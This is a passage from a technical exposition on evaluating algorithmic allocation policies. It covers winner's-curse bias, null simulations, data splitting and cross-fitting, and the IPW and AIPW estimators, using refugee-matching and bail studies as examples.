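In the null simulation, bootstrapped LASSO models also gave a stable estimate of a gain that did not exist, which weakens the reassurance that Ahani's group drew from the stability of their refitted models. Bastani and colleagues expect the bias that survives resampling to shrink as the training data grow, but they do not know how quickly, so an analyst cannot tell whether a particular dataset is large enough.

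### What a false gain says about a real claim

The experiment measures how readily a method reports a gain that does not exist. Even a method that always reports a large gain will sometimes be right, so the experiment does not show whether the refugee algorithms work. Bastani and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prove them ineffective.

A claimed gain of 41% supports an algorithm only if the method would have been likely to produce a lower figure had the algorithm been useless. If the method produces about 60% for a useless algorithm under similar conditions, the 41% is very weak evidence, and the case for the algorithm needs other support. For the refugee algorithm, that support came from the later reply by Bansak and colleagues, whose estimates from observed outcomes were close to the original figures.

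The weak point of the argument is "similar conditions." Bastani and colleagues trained their own boosted trees with a standard software library, so the 60% applies to their version of the 2018 method, not to the models the original team fitted. Bansak and colleagues describe restraints on their models, such as limits on tree size and training on random subsamples, that strongly affect how much a boosted model overfits. The most informative null simulation would therefore be one that the original team ran with its own code on its own records.

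Using the experiment to choose a type of model would also be a mistake. Bastani and colleagues warn against concluding that LASSO or honest forests are less biased, because both had larger biases than the boosted trees under other simulation settings. They give the same warning about the good result for bootstrapped forests.

Even within one project, having the smallest null gain is a poor reason to choose a predictor. A predictor that ignores the city would produce no gain in a null simulation, but it would be useless for matching.

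### Varying the data and adding a known gain

Since the false gain depends on the artificial data, one version of the data is not enough. An analyst can vary the amount of noise, the size of the training set, the number of small cities and the differences between cities, check that each change has its intended effect, and report the range of false gains. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, the first design was meant to vary how much of the historical data was relevant to the new policy by changing how strictly the old policy followed its scores. This made almost no difference. The effective sample size, a measure of how much usable information the weighted data contain, only fell from 56% to 52% of the cases. The design worked once it also varied how much the old and new policies disagreed about whom to treat.

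Runs with a known positive gain instead test whether the method can recover the size of a real benefit. To create such a gain, the analyst adds a term for particular combinations of case and action. Suppose two equally large groups of refugees are placed in two equally large cities, and each group's chance of work is 5 percentage points higher in one city and 5 points lower in the other. If the groups do better in different cities, random placement gains nothing on average and perfect matching gains 5 points.

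In each run, the analyst should record the gain the method reports, the true gain of the assignment it chose and the largest gain any assignment could achieve. If the method reports a gain of 12 points, but its assignment achieves 4 and the best possible is 5, its choices are good but its estimate is much too high. If the reported and true gains are both 1 point, the estimate is right but the predictor has missed most of the possible gain. A null simulation alone cannot distinguish these cases.

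The real benefit might take many forms, so the added effects should too. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* combined real characteristics from a standard dataset with six kinds of artificial outcomes. The treatment effect was linear, curved or confined to a subgroup, each with two levels of noise. The design also kept the average outcome well above zero, because percentage errors become very large when the baseline is close to zero. For the same reason, refugee results are easier to judge in percentage points. The 73% gain in the 2018 Swiss test was 11 points, smaller than the American gain of 14 points, or 41%.

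The size of the added effect also matters. Berman and colleagues compared corrections for the winner's curse, several of which depend on a setting that the user has to choose. Values that worked well for small effects did worse when there was no effect, and vice versa. A team that adjusts its method until the null gain disappears may therefore make the method worse at measuring a real gain.

The team should report the null gain next to the claimed gain, in the same units and with its range over the runs. A claimed gain of 14 points is much less convincing if the null gain is 12 points than if it is 1.

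### Why subtracting the null gain does not work

Subtracting the null gain from the claimed gain is not a reliable way to correct for the method's bias. For the American refugees, it would turn a claimed gain of 14 points into a loss of about 6, implying that the algorithm reduces employment. But Bansak and colleagues' estimates from observed outcomes for the same models were all positive, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

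Subtracting the bias measured on data with no possible gain fails because the bias changes when there is something to gain. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options, the bias falls from 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error when the options are equal to 0.21 when neighbouring options are two standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, an analyst who measures the bias with equal options will subtract about 4.2 points. If neighbouring options are really 10 points apart, the bias is only about 1 point, so the analyst's adjusted estimate will be about 3 points too low.

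The bias can be negative if a model understates real differences in where people do well, as Bansak and colleagues think theirs may have done. A null simulation contains no such differences, so it cannot reveal this error.

Comparing the reported gain with results from artificial data with known gains is better than subtracting the null gain. Suppose a method reports a gain of 14 points on the real data. On artificial data with true gains of 0, 5 and 10 points, it reports 9, 11 and 14 points on average. Subtracting the null gain of 9 would give 5 points, but a true gain of 10 best reproduces the 14 points reported on the real data. If individual runs vary by 3 or 4 points, true gains of 5 and perhaps even 0 are also plausible. This range depends on how closely the artificial data resemble the real data, so other plausible versions of the artificial data may widen it.

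## Splitting the data between design and evaluation

Splitting the data keeps the design predictor's chance errors out of the evaluation. But computing a simulated gain uses data at several steps, and splitting the data at one step may not protect the others from such errors.

### What can be split

The first use of the data is to fit the design predictor. Three later steps can each have their own records:

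| Step with its own data | Fault it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation, including the choice of its settings | The predictor has already seen the outcomes of the people it assigns, so its predictions for them contain their own luck. | Fewer cases to train the predictor |
| Evaluation predictor | The evaluation repeats the design predictor's chance errors. | Two predictors, each trained on less data and therefore noisier |
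| Final estimate from observed outcomes | Lucky outcomes help to select a policy and then count in its favour. | Outcomes from which neither predictor can learn |

Splitting the data leaves few cases per action when there are many actions. In the null simulation by Bastani and colleagues, 33,000 refugees went to 43 places. Suppose an analyst used 40% of them for the design predictor, 40% for the evaluation predictor and 20% for the final estimate. The design predictor would learn from about 307 people per place instead of 770, and only about 86 of the 307 would be free cases, the ones the algorithm assigns. The final sample would contain about 1,850 free cases. If the places were equally large, about 43 of those people would have gone where the policy would have sent them, and the estimated gain would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A policy built on less data also tends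 to produce a smaller true gain.

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data by using every case for both design and evaluation. The analyst divides the cases into, say, five folds, fits the models on four of them, applies the models to the fifth, and repeats this with each of the other folds held out. The analyst never evaluates models on the cases used to fit them. Capacity limits make this awkward for matching problems. A town that took 12 refugees has room for two or three in each fold, so the optimiser solves a slightly different problem from the real one.

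Members of one refugee family should all go into the same fold, because they arrive in the same town and may find work through the same employer. If a father is in the training data and his daughter is in the test data, the predictor has been fitted partly to chance events that also affected her outcome. A random split also cannot show how well a policy works when the job market changes. That requires testing the policy on people who arrived later than those in the training data.

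### Choices made before the split

The split protects the evaluation only from choices made without the held-out cases, and analysts often make choices earlier than they realise. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the settings of a learning algorithm, such as the smallest group a decision tree may form, from those of the steps that prepare the data, such as how to fill in missing values or which variables to keep. Researchers usually tune an algorithm's settings with an automated search, which they know they must account for. But they often choose the preparation steps by manual trial and error without recognising this as tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it in the evaluation.

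In refugee matching, such choices include whether to pool small towns and what to do when someone's education is missing. If the analyst tries four versions and keeps the one with the largest gain on the test cases, the analyst has used those cases to design the policy. Sauer and colleagues warn that after tuning, even ordinary cross-validation may give a biased result. The analyst can repeat the whole search inside each training portion, without using the test fold, or set the final test cases aside before making any of these choices.

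Some preparation steps also depend on values estimated from the data. If the analyst replaces missing ages with the average age, they should calculate that average from the training cases and use it to fill the gaps in the test cases too.

### One finished policy or the procedure that makes policies

A single split and cross-validation estimate different quantities. Let D be the dataset and π_D the policy that a method learns from it. The value of the policy is V(π_D), the average outcome if everyone in the population followed the policy. The value of the method is the average of V(π_D) over all the datasets of the same size that the analyst might have drawn.

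A method's average gain can differ greatly from the gain of the policy it learns from one dataset. Suppose that half of all possible datasets lead the method to a policy that gains 10 points, and the other half lead it to a policy that loses 2. The method gains 4 points on average, but an agency that adopts one of its policies will either gain 10 points or lose 2.

To estimate the value of a finished policy, the analyst learns it once and tests it unchanged on cases that weren't used to learn it. Cross-validation learns a new policy for each fold and averages the results, so it estimates the value of the learning procedure when run on slightly less data than the full dataset. An agency that will install one policy without changing it needs the value of that policy, but the value of the procedure is more relevant if the agency plans to relearn the policy every year.

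Teams often cross-validate a method, then train a final policy on all the data and report the cross-validated gain as that policy's gain. This is reasonable if the policies from different folds mostly agree, which the team can check by counting how often those policies send the same person to the same place. If they often disagree, the cross-validated gain may be a poor estimate for the policy that the agency will use.

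### Refitting the predictor but keeping the policy

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* showed in an experiment that cross-fitting outcome predictors, now a routine precaution, can make the overestimate worse if the policy stays the same. The experiment concerned programmes that can treat only a fixed share of people, such as a retention offer for a fifth of a firm's customers. The policy ranks everyone by estimated benefit and treats those at the top.

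Eight settings used artificial outcomes, so the true value of every policy was known. The baseline was a doubly robust estimate computed on the same data used to learn the policy and fit the predictor. This kind of estimate takes the predictor's average prediction and corrects it with the weighted errors the predictor makes on observed outcomes. The first alternative kept the policy and refitted only the predictor, using folds other than the one being evaluated. The second also relearned the policy on those folds and tested each version on the fold left out.

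| Setting | Overestimate at the start | Error after refitting only the predictor | Error after relearning the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic data | 23.6% of the true value | 36% larger | 92% smaller |
| Real infants' characteristics, standard artificial outcomes | 6.9% | 18% larger | 69% smaller |
| The same characteristics, six other kinds of outcome | 5.9 to 39.4% | 16 to 27% larger | 58 to 82% smaller |

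A cleaner predictor can make the estimate worse. Suppose a customer received the offer and, by luck, spent $10 more than anyone could have expected. The policy learned from her record, so it is more likely to recommend the offer for her. She had a 50% chance of receiving it, so the doubly robust correction gives her prediction error a weight of two.

If the predictor also learned from her record, its prediction for her may include half of the luck. The prediction is then $5 too high, and the remaining $5 of error counts double, so her contribution is $15 too high. If the predictor was fitted to other customers, its prediction includes none of her luck. The whole $10 becomes prediction error and counts double, so her contribution is $20 too high. Both overestimates start with the policy, which selected her partly because she was lucky. If the policy came from other customers' records, her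 luck would not affect whether it selected her, and good and bad luck would cancel out over many customers.

There is an opposing effect, because a predictor that learns from lucky customers also raises its predictions for similar customers who did not receive the offer. Refitting on other folds removes that error. The net result therefore depends on the data and the type of model. The study gives an exact formula for the difference between the two estimates, but the sign and size of that difference have to be measured. In one simple theoretical case, with equally good options and moderate weights, refitting barely changes the estimate.

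Further checks mostly showed the same direction of effect. When the predictor was of a different type from the model behind the policy, refitting only the predictor increased the optimism in four of five datasets and had almost no effect in the fifth. It also increased the optimism in data on 11,400 pairs of twins, where each twin's recorded outcome can stand in for the other's missing counterfactual. In three datasets from randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes, however, the original estimates were not too high, so there was no optimism to remove.

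The error reductions of 58 to 92% come from comparing the estimate for each relearned policy with that policy's own true value. The estimate is therefore much more accurate for the value of the procedure, which is a different estimand, or target quantity, from the value of the original policy. In two settings, the study also compared the new estimate with the original policy's true value, and the error was still 89% and 69% lower. Changing the estimand reduced accuracy little in those settings, but this may not hold elsewhere.

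Seven of the eight settings use the characteristics of the same infants, so the settings are also less varied than they may appear. Every experiment involved a choice between treating and not treating, at equal cost, with simulated past decisions whose probabilities were known. Matching people to dozens of places might produce effects of a different size. Still, if the same outcomes would be used to learn and evaluate the policy, the analyst should split the data before learning it. This particular bias does not arise if the policy was learned from an independent sample.

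### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used a more elaborate split to study bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits at home or in jail while the case proceeds. In New York, the main legal concern is whether the defendant will return to court. The team trained an algorithm to predict the risk of a missed court date, which they call "crime" for short, and simulated a rule that releases the lowest-risk defendants first.

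They had 758,027 cases from 2008 to 2013 and divided them as follows:

| Purpose | Cases |
|---|---|
| Train the release rule | about 222,000 (40% of the working data) |
| Train a second model to fill in missing outcomes | about 222,000 (40%) |
| Compare the rule with the judges | about 111,000 (20%) |
| Final sample, left untouched until the last version of the paper | 203,338 |

The final sample combined a random selection of cases, all cases from some randomly chosen judges, and all cases from the last six months. It could therefore show whether a rule worked only for the judges or period used to train it. Locking this sample away also protected the results from the many small decisions researchers make while revising a paper.

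Fewer outcomes are missing here than in refugee matching. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the analyst knows the outcome for anyone the algorithm would jail. If the judge released someone whom the algorithm would also release, court records show what happened. The second model is needed only to predict outcomes for people whom the judge jailed and the algorithm would release. Using this model, the team estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

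The second model learned from separate cases, so it did not repeat the release rule's chance errors, but the two could still share systematic errors. Both models learned only from defendants whom judges had released. If judges jailed some people for good reasons that are missing from the records, such as how they behaved in the courtroom, both models would underestimate the danger of releasing them. The untouched final sample does not solve this problem, because nobody knows what its jailed defendants would have done either.

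The team dealt with this objection in two other ways. They repeated the simulation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than released ones with similar records, to see how large this hidden difference would have to be to overturn the result. They also made a comparison that needs no predicted outcomes, using the fact that some judges are much more lenient than others.

That comparison relies on cases reaching judges more or less at random within a court and period, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 83 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 76. The analyst ranks the 83 by predicted risk and marks the seven riskiest for jail. Court records show which of those seven missed a court date, so the analyst can count how many missed dates the algorithm would have prevented by jailing them. The stricter judges' records show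 how much crime they prevented by jailing seven more people.

The algorithm could have matched the stricter judges' reduction in crime while jailing only about half as many additional people. It uses a predictor to choose whom to jail but is scored on observed outcomes, so an error in the predictor makes the algorithm look worse.

The comparison supports a narrower claim than the headline figures. It tests what happens when the algorithm jails more of the people whom lenient judges released, but it cannot test the effect of releasing people whom even those judges jailed. The 41.9% reduction in jailing includes releasing some of them, so it still depends on the second model. More lenient judges leave fewer outcomes missing, and a judge who released everyone would leave none missing.

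Refugee matching has no equally convenient comparison. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so that outcome is known in advance, but no placement makes a refugee's outcome known in advance.

### Using the same held-out cases again

Held-out data lose some of their value for evaluation each time an analyst looks at a result and changes the policy in response. Those changes make the policy depend on the held-out cases, even though the cases never enter the training set.

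*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises how quickly reusing a test set can make estimates of predictors' accuracy unreliable. If someone fixes k models before seeing any of n test cases, the largest error among their test scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If each new model can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow to the order of √(k/n). With 1,000 test cases and 100 models, these errors are about 7 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants. A simple way to approach the larger error is to try many models, keep those that happen to score well and let them vote.

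In practice, the damage has often been much smaller. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to test image classifiers. When another team built a new test set in the same way, accuracy fell, but the models that had done better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. Mania and colleagues attribute some of the old test set's durability to similarity among the models. Across 66 ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% expected from independent mistakes. Similar models tend to be lucky on the same images, so trying another one adds fewer chances of a high score. Accounting for this similarity roughly quadrupled the number of models that the test set could safely evaluate, provided that researchers chose them in advance.

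Candidate policies for the same problem often resemble each other too, which reduces the exaggeration from picking the highest estimate. But policy evaluation starts with much less information than ImageNet, which had 50,000 test images, each with a correct label. In the null simulation, estimates from observed outcomes had a standard error of about 12 points. If a team tried 20 equally good policies and the errors were independent, the one with the highest estimate would look about 22 points better than it was. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.75, the exaggeration would still be about 11 points.

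There are several ways to limit the problem:

- Use one held-out sample to compare versions and keep another for a single final test, as the bail researchers did.
- Decide in advance how many versions to test, and keep a record of every test, including those that led nowhere.
- Reveal a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best. Analysts then learn less about the test cases from unsuccessful attempts. The Ladder mechanism works along these lines.
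- Add a little random noise to each score before showing it. In the worst case, this allows roughly the square of the number of tests that exact scores would allow, though the noise makes small improvements harder to see.

Collecting new cases is better than any of these when the agency can wait. Refugee agencies receive new arrivals every month, so they can test a policy fixed in January on people who arrive in spring.

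### Corrections that keep the full sample

Some statisticians prefer to use all the data for both design and evaluation, and then correct the result for the selection. This keeps the full sample for both steps, but the analyst must know enough about the selection to calculate its effect.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, start from the fact that the winning estimate had to beat the others. Suppose an analyst compares two cities, and the estimated effects have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner's estimate is 9. If the other city's estimate is 8, the analyst would have reported the first city only if its estimate exceeded 8, so a value of 9 is weak evidence of a large effect. The correction looks for the true effect that would make a winning estimate equally likely to fall above or below 9:

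| Estimate for the losing city | Corrected estimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| −5 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | −7.5 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but a near tie can produce a very low estimate with a very wide confidence interval. The paper therefore also proposes a hybrid method that rules out the most extreme corrections by combining this calculation with an interval wide enough to cover all the options at once.

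The method is valid when the analyst picks the option with the highest estimate from a fixed list, and the estimates are close to normally distributed around the true values, with known or well-estimated variances and correlations. A comparison of several complete policies on one randomised dataset can meet these conditions. If the analyst also rejected some options for unrecorded reasons, the calculation corrects for a different selection process from the one that took place.

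Zrnic and Fithian (2025), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, begin with intervals that cover every option at once. In the example, a 95% interval for a single city extends 9.8 points either side of the estimate. To cover ten cities simultaneously, each interval has to extend about 14 points. That is wider than necessary if eight of the cities are too far behind to have had a real chance of coming first. Their "zoom" correction concentrates on the options that could plausibly have come first. With two serious contenders, each interval needs to extend closer to 11.2 points, the distance needed to cover two cities, than to 14.

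This method adapts to how close the leading options' estimates are and allows the options' errors to be correlated in any way. Some versions do not assume normal errors. But it needs a defined list of candidates and valid information about the uncertainty of their estimates. Neither method is easy to apply to matching 1,000 refugees to 43 places, where the optimiser searches an enormous number of possible assignments. They are better suited to choosing among a few finished policies. They also correct only for chance, so a predictor's systematic errors remain in the corrected result.

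Iyengar and colleagues take a different approach that can handle a continuous range of decisions. Their Optimizer's Information Criterion extends the Akaike information criterion, a standard formula that penalises statistical models for fitting their own data too well. The new criterion calculates how much a decision's average loss on the data used to choose it understates its expected loss on new data, and adds the difference back.

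In a simple case, a planner chooses a number to match future demand and is judged by squared error. She uses the average of n past observations, which have variance σ². The expected squared error is σ²(1 − 1/n) on those observations, because the number was fitted to them, and σ²(1 + 1/n) on new ones, so the correction is 2σ²/n. With 100 observations and a variance of 1, the uncorrected error is 0.99 and the true error is 1.01. Five-fold cross-validation gives about 1.0125, which is slightly too high because each decision uses only 80 observations.

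For more complicated decisions, the criterion is calculated from how sensitive the decision is to each observation and how the cost responds to small changes in the decision. This takes only one optimisation, whereas leaving out each observation in turn requires one per observation. Iyengar and colleagues tested the criterion by using it to choose how cautious a portfolio of 40 assets should be, based on 100 observations. The uncorrected average underestimated the cost and five-fold cross-validation overestimated it, but the new criterion was close enough to the true cost to find the best level of caution.

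The correction is an approximation for large samples. It assumes that the observations are independent and come from one distribution, and that the analyst can work out mathematically how the decision rule responds to the data. It estimates the procedure's average performance over possible datasets. Above all, the analyst must be able to calculate how every possible decision would have performed in every past case. This is possible for a portfolio, because past returns show how any mix of the assets would have performed. Refugee records do not allow this calculation, so an analyst needs another source for the missing outcomes before using the basic version of the criterion.

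## Estimating the gain from outcomes that were observed

When staff made the same decision a new policy would have made, the record includes the outcome. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) estimates the policy's value from these matching cases alone. Augmented IPW (AIPW) uses them to correct a predictor's estimate.

### Weighting the cases that match

Suppose 1,000 refugees each had an equal chance of going to any of four places. About 250 of them went where the policy would have sent them. If 90 of those 250 found work, the estimated employment rate under the policy is 36%.

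Real places differ in size, so some recommendations produce far more matches than others. Say the policy sends 100 people to a city that received half of all refugees, and another 100 to a town that received 2%. About 50 people in the first group will match, but only 2 in the second. IPW gives each matching person a weight of one over the propensity, so the 50 count twice each and the 2 count 50 times each. Both groups then stand for 100 people, as they should:

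IPW estimate = (1/n) × [m₁y₁/p₁ + … + mₙyₙ/pₙ]

Here n is the number of people in the evaluation. For person i, yᵢ is the outcome (1 for a job, 0 for none), and mᵢ is 1 if she went where the policy would send her and 0 otherwise. The propensity pᵢ is the probability that the old practice would send her there.

The estimate is right on average. Let qᵢ be person i's true chance of work in the recommended place. She went there with probability pᵢ, in which case her term averages qᵢ/pᵢ, and otherwise her term is zero. Her average contribution is therefore pᵢ × qᵢ/pᵢ = qᵢ, which is her chance of work under the policy. The formula contains no predictions, so a predictor that overrates a place cannot raise the estimate.

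The number of matches also varies by chance. If 275 people had matched in the four-place example and 99 of them had jobs, the formula would give 39.6%, although only 36% of the matching people had jobs. Analysts often avoid this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n. This estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but it usually varies less and cannot exceed 100%. Bansak and colleagues used this version for the refugee data.

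### How much information the matches carry

With 250 matches and an employment rate of 36%, the standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64/250), or about 3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate. With 40 equally likely places, only about 25 of the 1,000 people match. If 9 of them have jobs, the estimate is again 36%, but the standard error is 9.6 points and the interval runs from about 17% to 55%. An agency whose current rate is 30% could not tell from this interval whether the policy would raise or lower employment.

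Unequal weights reduce the information further. Analysts measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 20 of the 25 matches come from places with a propensity of 10% and 5 from places with a propensity of 1%. The weights are 10 and 100, so the effective sample size is 700²/52,000, or about 9. The 5 people with a weight of 100 account for 500 of the 700 units of weight, and if one more of them had found a job, the estimate would be 14 percentage points higher.

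A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but there is no universal threshold. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found that the level that signalled danger changed with the size of the dataset. It also found that effective sample size ranked different sets of past data fairly well by how badly IPW would do, but was much worse at ranking candidate policies on the same data, which is the comparison most analysts face.

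### Correcting a predictor with its observed errors

AIPW starts with the model-based estimate and adds a correction from the matching cases. Let fᵢ be the predicted outcome for person i in the recommended place:

AIPW estimate = average over all n people of [fᵢ + mᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/pᵢ]

In the four-place example, suppose the design predictor's average for the whole group at their recommended places is 48%. For the 250 people who went to their recommended places, its average was 47%, but only 36% found work. The predictor was 11 points too high for these people, so the AIPW estimate is 48 − 11 = 37%. This is one point above the IPW estimate because the predictor's average is one point lower for these 250 people than for the whole group.

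The correction works for any predictor, however bad, if the propensities are right and nobody used the outcomes in the evaluation to fit the predictor or build the policy. Person i's correction averages pᵢ × (qᵢ − fᵢ)/pᵢ = qᵢ − fᵢ, and adding the prediction fᵢ gives qᵢ. The analyst can therefore use even the design predictor. Its predictions at the chosen places are likely to be too high, but the same errors appear among the matching cases, and AIPW subtracts them.

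That restriction applies to the outcomes and past placements, but not to the people's characteristics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) prove that IPW remains unbiased when the policy depends on the training data and on the characteristics of the test cases. This matters for matching because an optimiser needs the whole list of arrivals before it can divide them among places.

A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier. With 40 equally likely places and a true rate of 36%, predicting 36% for everyone gives AIPW a standard error of 9.6 points. Predicting 90% for everyone raises it to about 14. Even a good predictor leaves much of the noise when the outcome is yes or no, because people with the same 36% chance of finding work will still have different outcomes. A predictor that explained a tenth of the variation in outcomes would lower the standard error only from 9.6 to 9.1 points.

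*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* reports a benchmark in which model-based evaluation was as accurate as AIPW when the policies came from separate data and the predictors were good. Typical errors were 2.9% of the true value for model-based evaluation and 3.0% for AIPW, compared with 5.7% for IPW. With much cruder predictors, the model-based error on one family of data rose from 3.6% to 9.9%, while the AIPW error rose from 3.7% to 4.9%. Model-based evaluation remained accurate on the two other families. However, its 95% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time, compared with 95% for AIPW.

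### What has to be true

Both methods need propensities that the agency recorded or that the analyst can defend, and these must account for everything that influenced both the placement and the outcome. If officers sent the most confident refugees to one city and confidence is not in the records, that city's matches will make the policy look better than it is. Bansak and colleagues concluded from empirical checks and conversations with the agency that, in their data, officers had placed refugees without family ties for reasons unrelated to their job prospects, or at most for reasons in the records.

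Every action that the policy recommends must also have had some chance of being chosen in the past. If officers never sent wheelchair users to an office, no records show how they would do there, and weighting other records cannot make up for that. The same problem arises with an office that opened last month, or when past decisions followed a fixed rule without randomness.

Finally, the estimate requires that one person's placement not affect another's outcome. Suppose a town used to receive 10 Congolese refugees a year and the policy would send it 60. The newcomers might compete for the same few jobs, or they might help each other find work. The matching cases come from when the town received 10 a year, so they cannot show the effect of sending 60. Both refugee research groups and their critics assume there are no such effects. This assumption is especially likely to fail when a policy concentrates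 similar people in the same places.

### When the analyst has to estimate the propensities

AIPW offers some protection if the propensities are wrong. Suppose the analyst uses p̂ when the true propensity is p. The average error in a person's contribution is then:

(1 − p/p̂) × (f − q)

AIPW's error is zero if either the propensity or the prediction is right, so statisticians also call the method doubly robust. Suppose the true propensity is 25%, the analyst uses 20%, and the predictor is 12 points too high. The AIPW estimate is then 3 points too low. IPW, which is AIPW with every prediction set to zero, gives an estimate 9 points too high if the true rate is 36%. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove the IPW error if every propensity were wrong by the same factor, but not if the factor varied.

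*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tested this by replacing the exact propensities with estimates in 540 test settings. IPW failed in a setting if its typical error exceeded 10% of the value it was estimating. The average errors below come from the 216 settings where the true value was known exactly:

| Propensities | Settings in which IPW failed | Average IPW error | Average AIPW error |
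|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.3% | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Estimated with boosted trees | 62.8% | 34.9% | 4.2% |
| Estimated with logistic regression | 46.3% | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Same estimate for everyone | 37.2% | 21.9% | 3.6% |

IPW was least accurate with the most flexible model, which produced some very small propensities and therefore some very large weights. Dividing by the sum of the weights greatly reduced the average error, keeping it between 5% and 10%.

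With crude propensities, the effective sample size also failed as a warning. When everyone had the same estimated propensity, every match had the same weight, so the effective sample size equaled the number of matches. It was highest where the old decisions followed the policy's own scores most closely. The true propensities varied most in those settings, so a single estimate was furthest from the truth there, and the worst settings looked the safest.

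These failure rates come from a hard case, in which the simulated decisions depended on a complicated score and the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the true propensities. An agency that placed people mainly by where it had room would be much easier to model. Even so, an agency can avoid the problem by recording the options and their probabilities when it makes each decision, which takes far less work than reconstructing them years later.

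### The refugee gains re-estimated

Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism of model-based evaluation to both refugee research groups before publishing it, and they say Bansak's group developed its new estimates in response. Bansak's group used data from Global Refuge, an American resettlement agency, to evaluate two sets of placements. One came from the exact models and assignments of the 2018 study, for people who arrived between October 2015 and September 2016. The other came from newer Bayesian models, for everyone who arrived in 2016.

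The group then varied the method. Some versions estimated each person's propensities from their characteristics instead of using each place's share of arrivals. Others pooled all places that received under 1% of arrivals. The newer models also placed some refugees one family at a time as they arrived, instead of all at once. These are the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

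| Version | Model-based | IPW | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 models | 13.2 | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) |
| 2018 models, small places pooled | 12.5 | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| 2018 models, estimated propensities | 13.2 | 13.0 (0.6 to 25.3) | 11.0 (−1.2 to 23.1) |
| 2018 models, pooled, estimated propensities | 12.5 | 20.7 (10.6 to 30.9) | 17.5 (8.0 to 27.1) |
| Newer models | 8.4 | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
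| Newer models, pooled | 7.8 | 1.6 (−7.7 to 10.9) | 7.1 (0.2 to 13.9) |
| Newer models, estimated propensities | 8.4 | 8.3 (1.1 to 15.5) | 8.6 (3.1 to 14.0) |
| Newer models, placed on arrival | 6.8 | 8.9 (−2.1 to 20.0) | 11.3 (2.5 to 20.2) |
| Newer models, placed on arrival, pooled | 6.5 | 10.3 (0.3 to 20.3) | 14.5 (6.2 to 22.9) |
| Newer models, placed on arrival, estimated propensities | 6.8 | 17.8 (1.2 to 34.4) | 19.7 (0.4 to 39.0) |

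The model-based gains range from 6.5 to 13.2 points, the IPW gains from 1.6 to 20.7 and the AIPW gains from 7.1 to 19.7. The IPW estimate is higher than the model-based estimate in six of the ten versions, and the AIPW estimate is higher in seven. This is evidence in the algorithm's favour, because the estimates from observed outcomes should mostly have been far below the model-based ones if the winner's curse had produced most of the predicted gain.

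The ten versions are not independent tests, though, because they use two sets of arrivals that overlap by nine months. A lucky group of refugees would raise many of the estimates together. The estimates also vary in ways that are hard to explain except as noise. Placing families as they arrive should work slightly less well than placing everyone at once, because later arrivals are still unknown, and the predicted gains are lower for placement on arrival. But with small places pooled, the IPW estimate of the gain is 10.3 points for placement on arrival and only 1.6 points for placing everyone at once.

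The intervals support a weaker conclusion than that of Bansak and colleagues, who write that the original results were "not driven by winner's curse bias". For the 2018 models, the standard error of the IPW estimate is 7.4 points, about what a simple random sample of 45 people would give. Based on the AIPW interval, the predicted gain of 13.2 points could be anywhere from 10 points too low to 18 points too high, so the true gain could be zero. If the algorithm had no effect, chance would produce an AIPW estimate of at least 9.6 points about 9% of the time, and an IPW estimate of at least 14.2 points about 3% of the time.

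Other versions give intervals that exclude a gain of zero, but each depends on an additional choice. Pooling changes the policy under evaluation. Using estimated propensities gives some of the narrowest intervals, but the published variance formula assumes the propensities are known, so these intervals leave out the uncertainty from estimating them. The formula also treats each person's placement as a separate draw, although families moved together. If relatives tend to find work together, all of the intervals are too narrow.

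The group also reports a variant, AIPW-local, which replaces each propensity with the share of people recommended to a place who went there. Its gains range from 8.0 to 14.7 points, and none of its intervals includes zero. But if nobody recommended to a place went there, the variant has no observed outcomes to correct the model's prediction with, so it uses the prediction unchanged. For the smallest places, it can therefore amount to model-based evaluation.

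The American algorithm probably raises employment, and a false gain as large as the 20 points in the artificial experiment looks unlikely. The true gain could still be anywhere from a few points to the mid-teens. This is compatible with Bastani and colleagues' finding that the 2018 calculation could not have distinguished a good algorithm from a useless one. The new estimates cover only one agency and do not test the Swiss gain of 11 points or the gains that Ahani's group reported for Annie MOORE.

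### Whether cautious predictions explain the result

The restraints on the 2018 models shrink high predictions towards the average, and Bansak and colleagues suggest that they may have done so too strongly.

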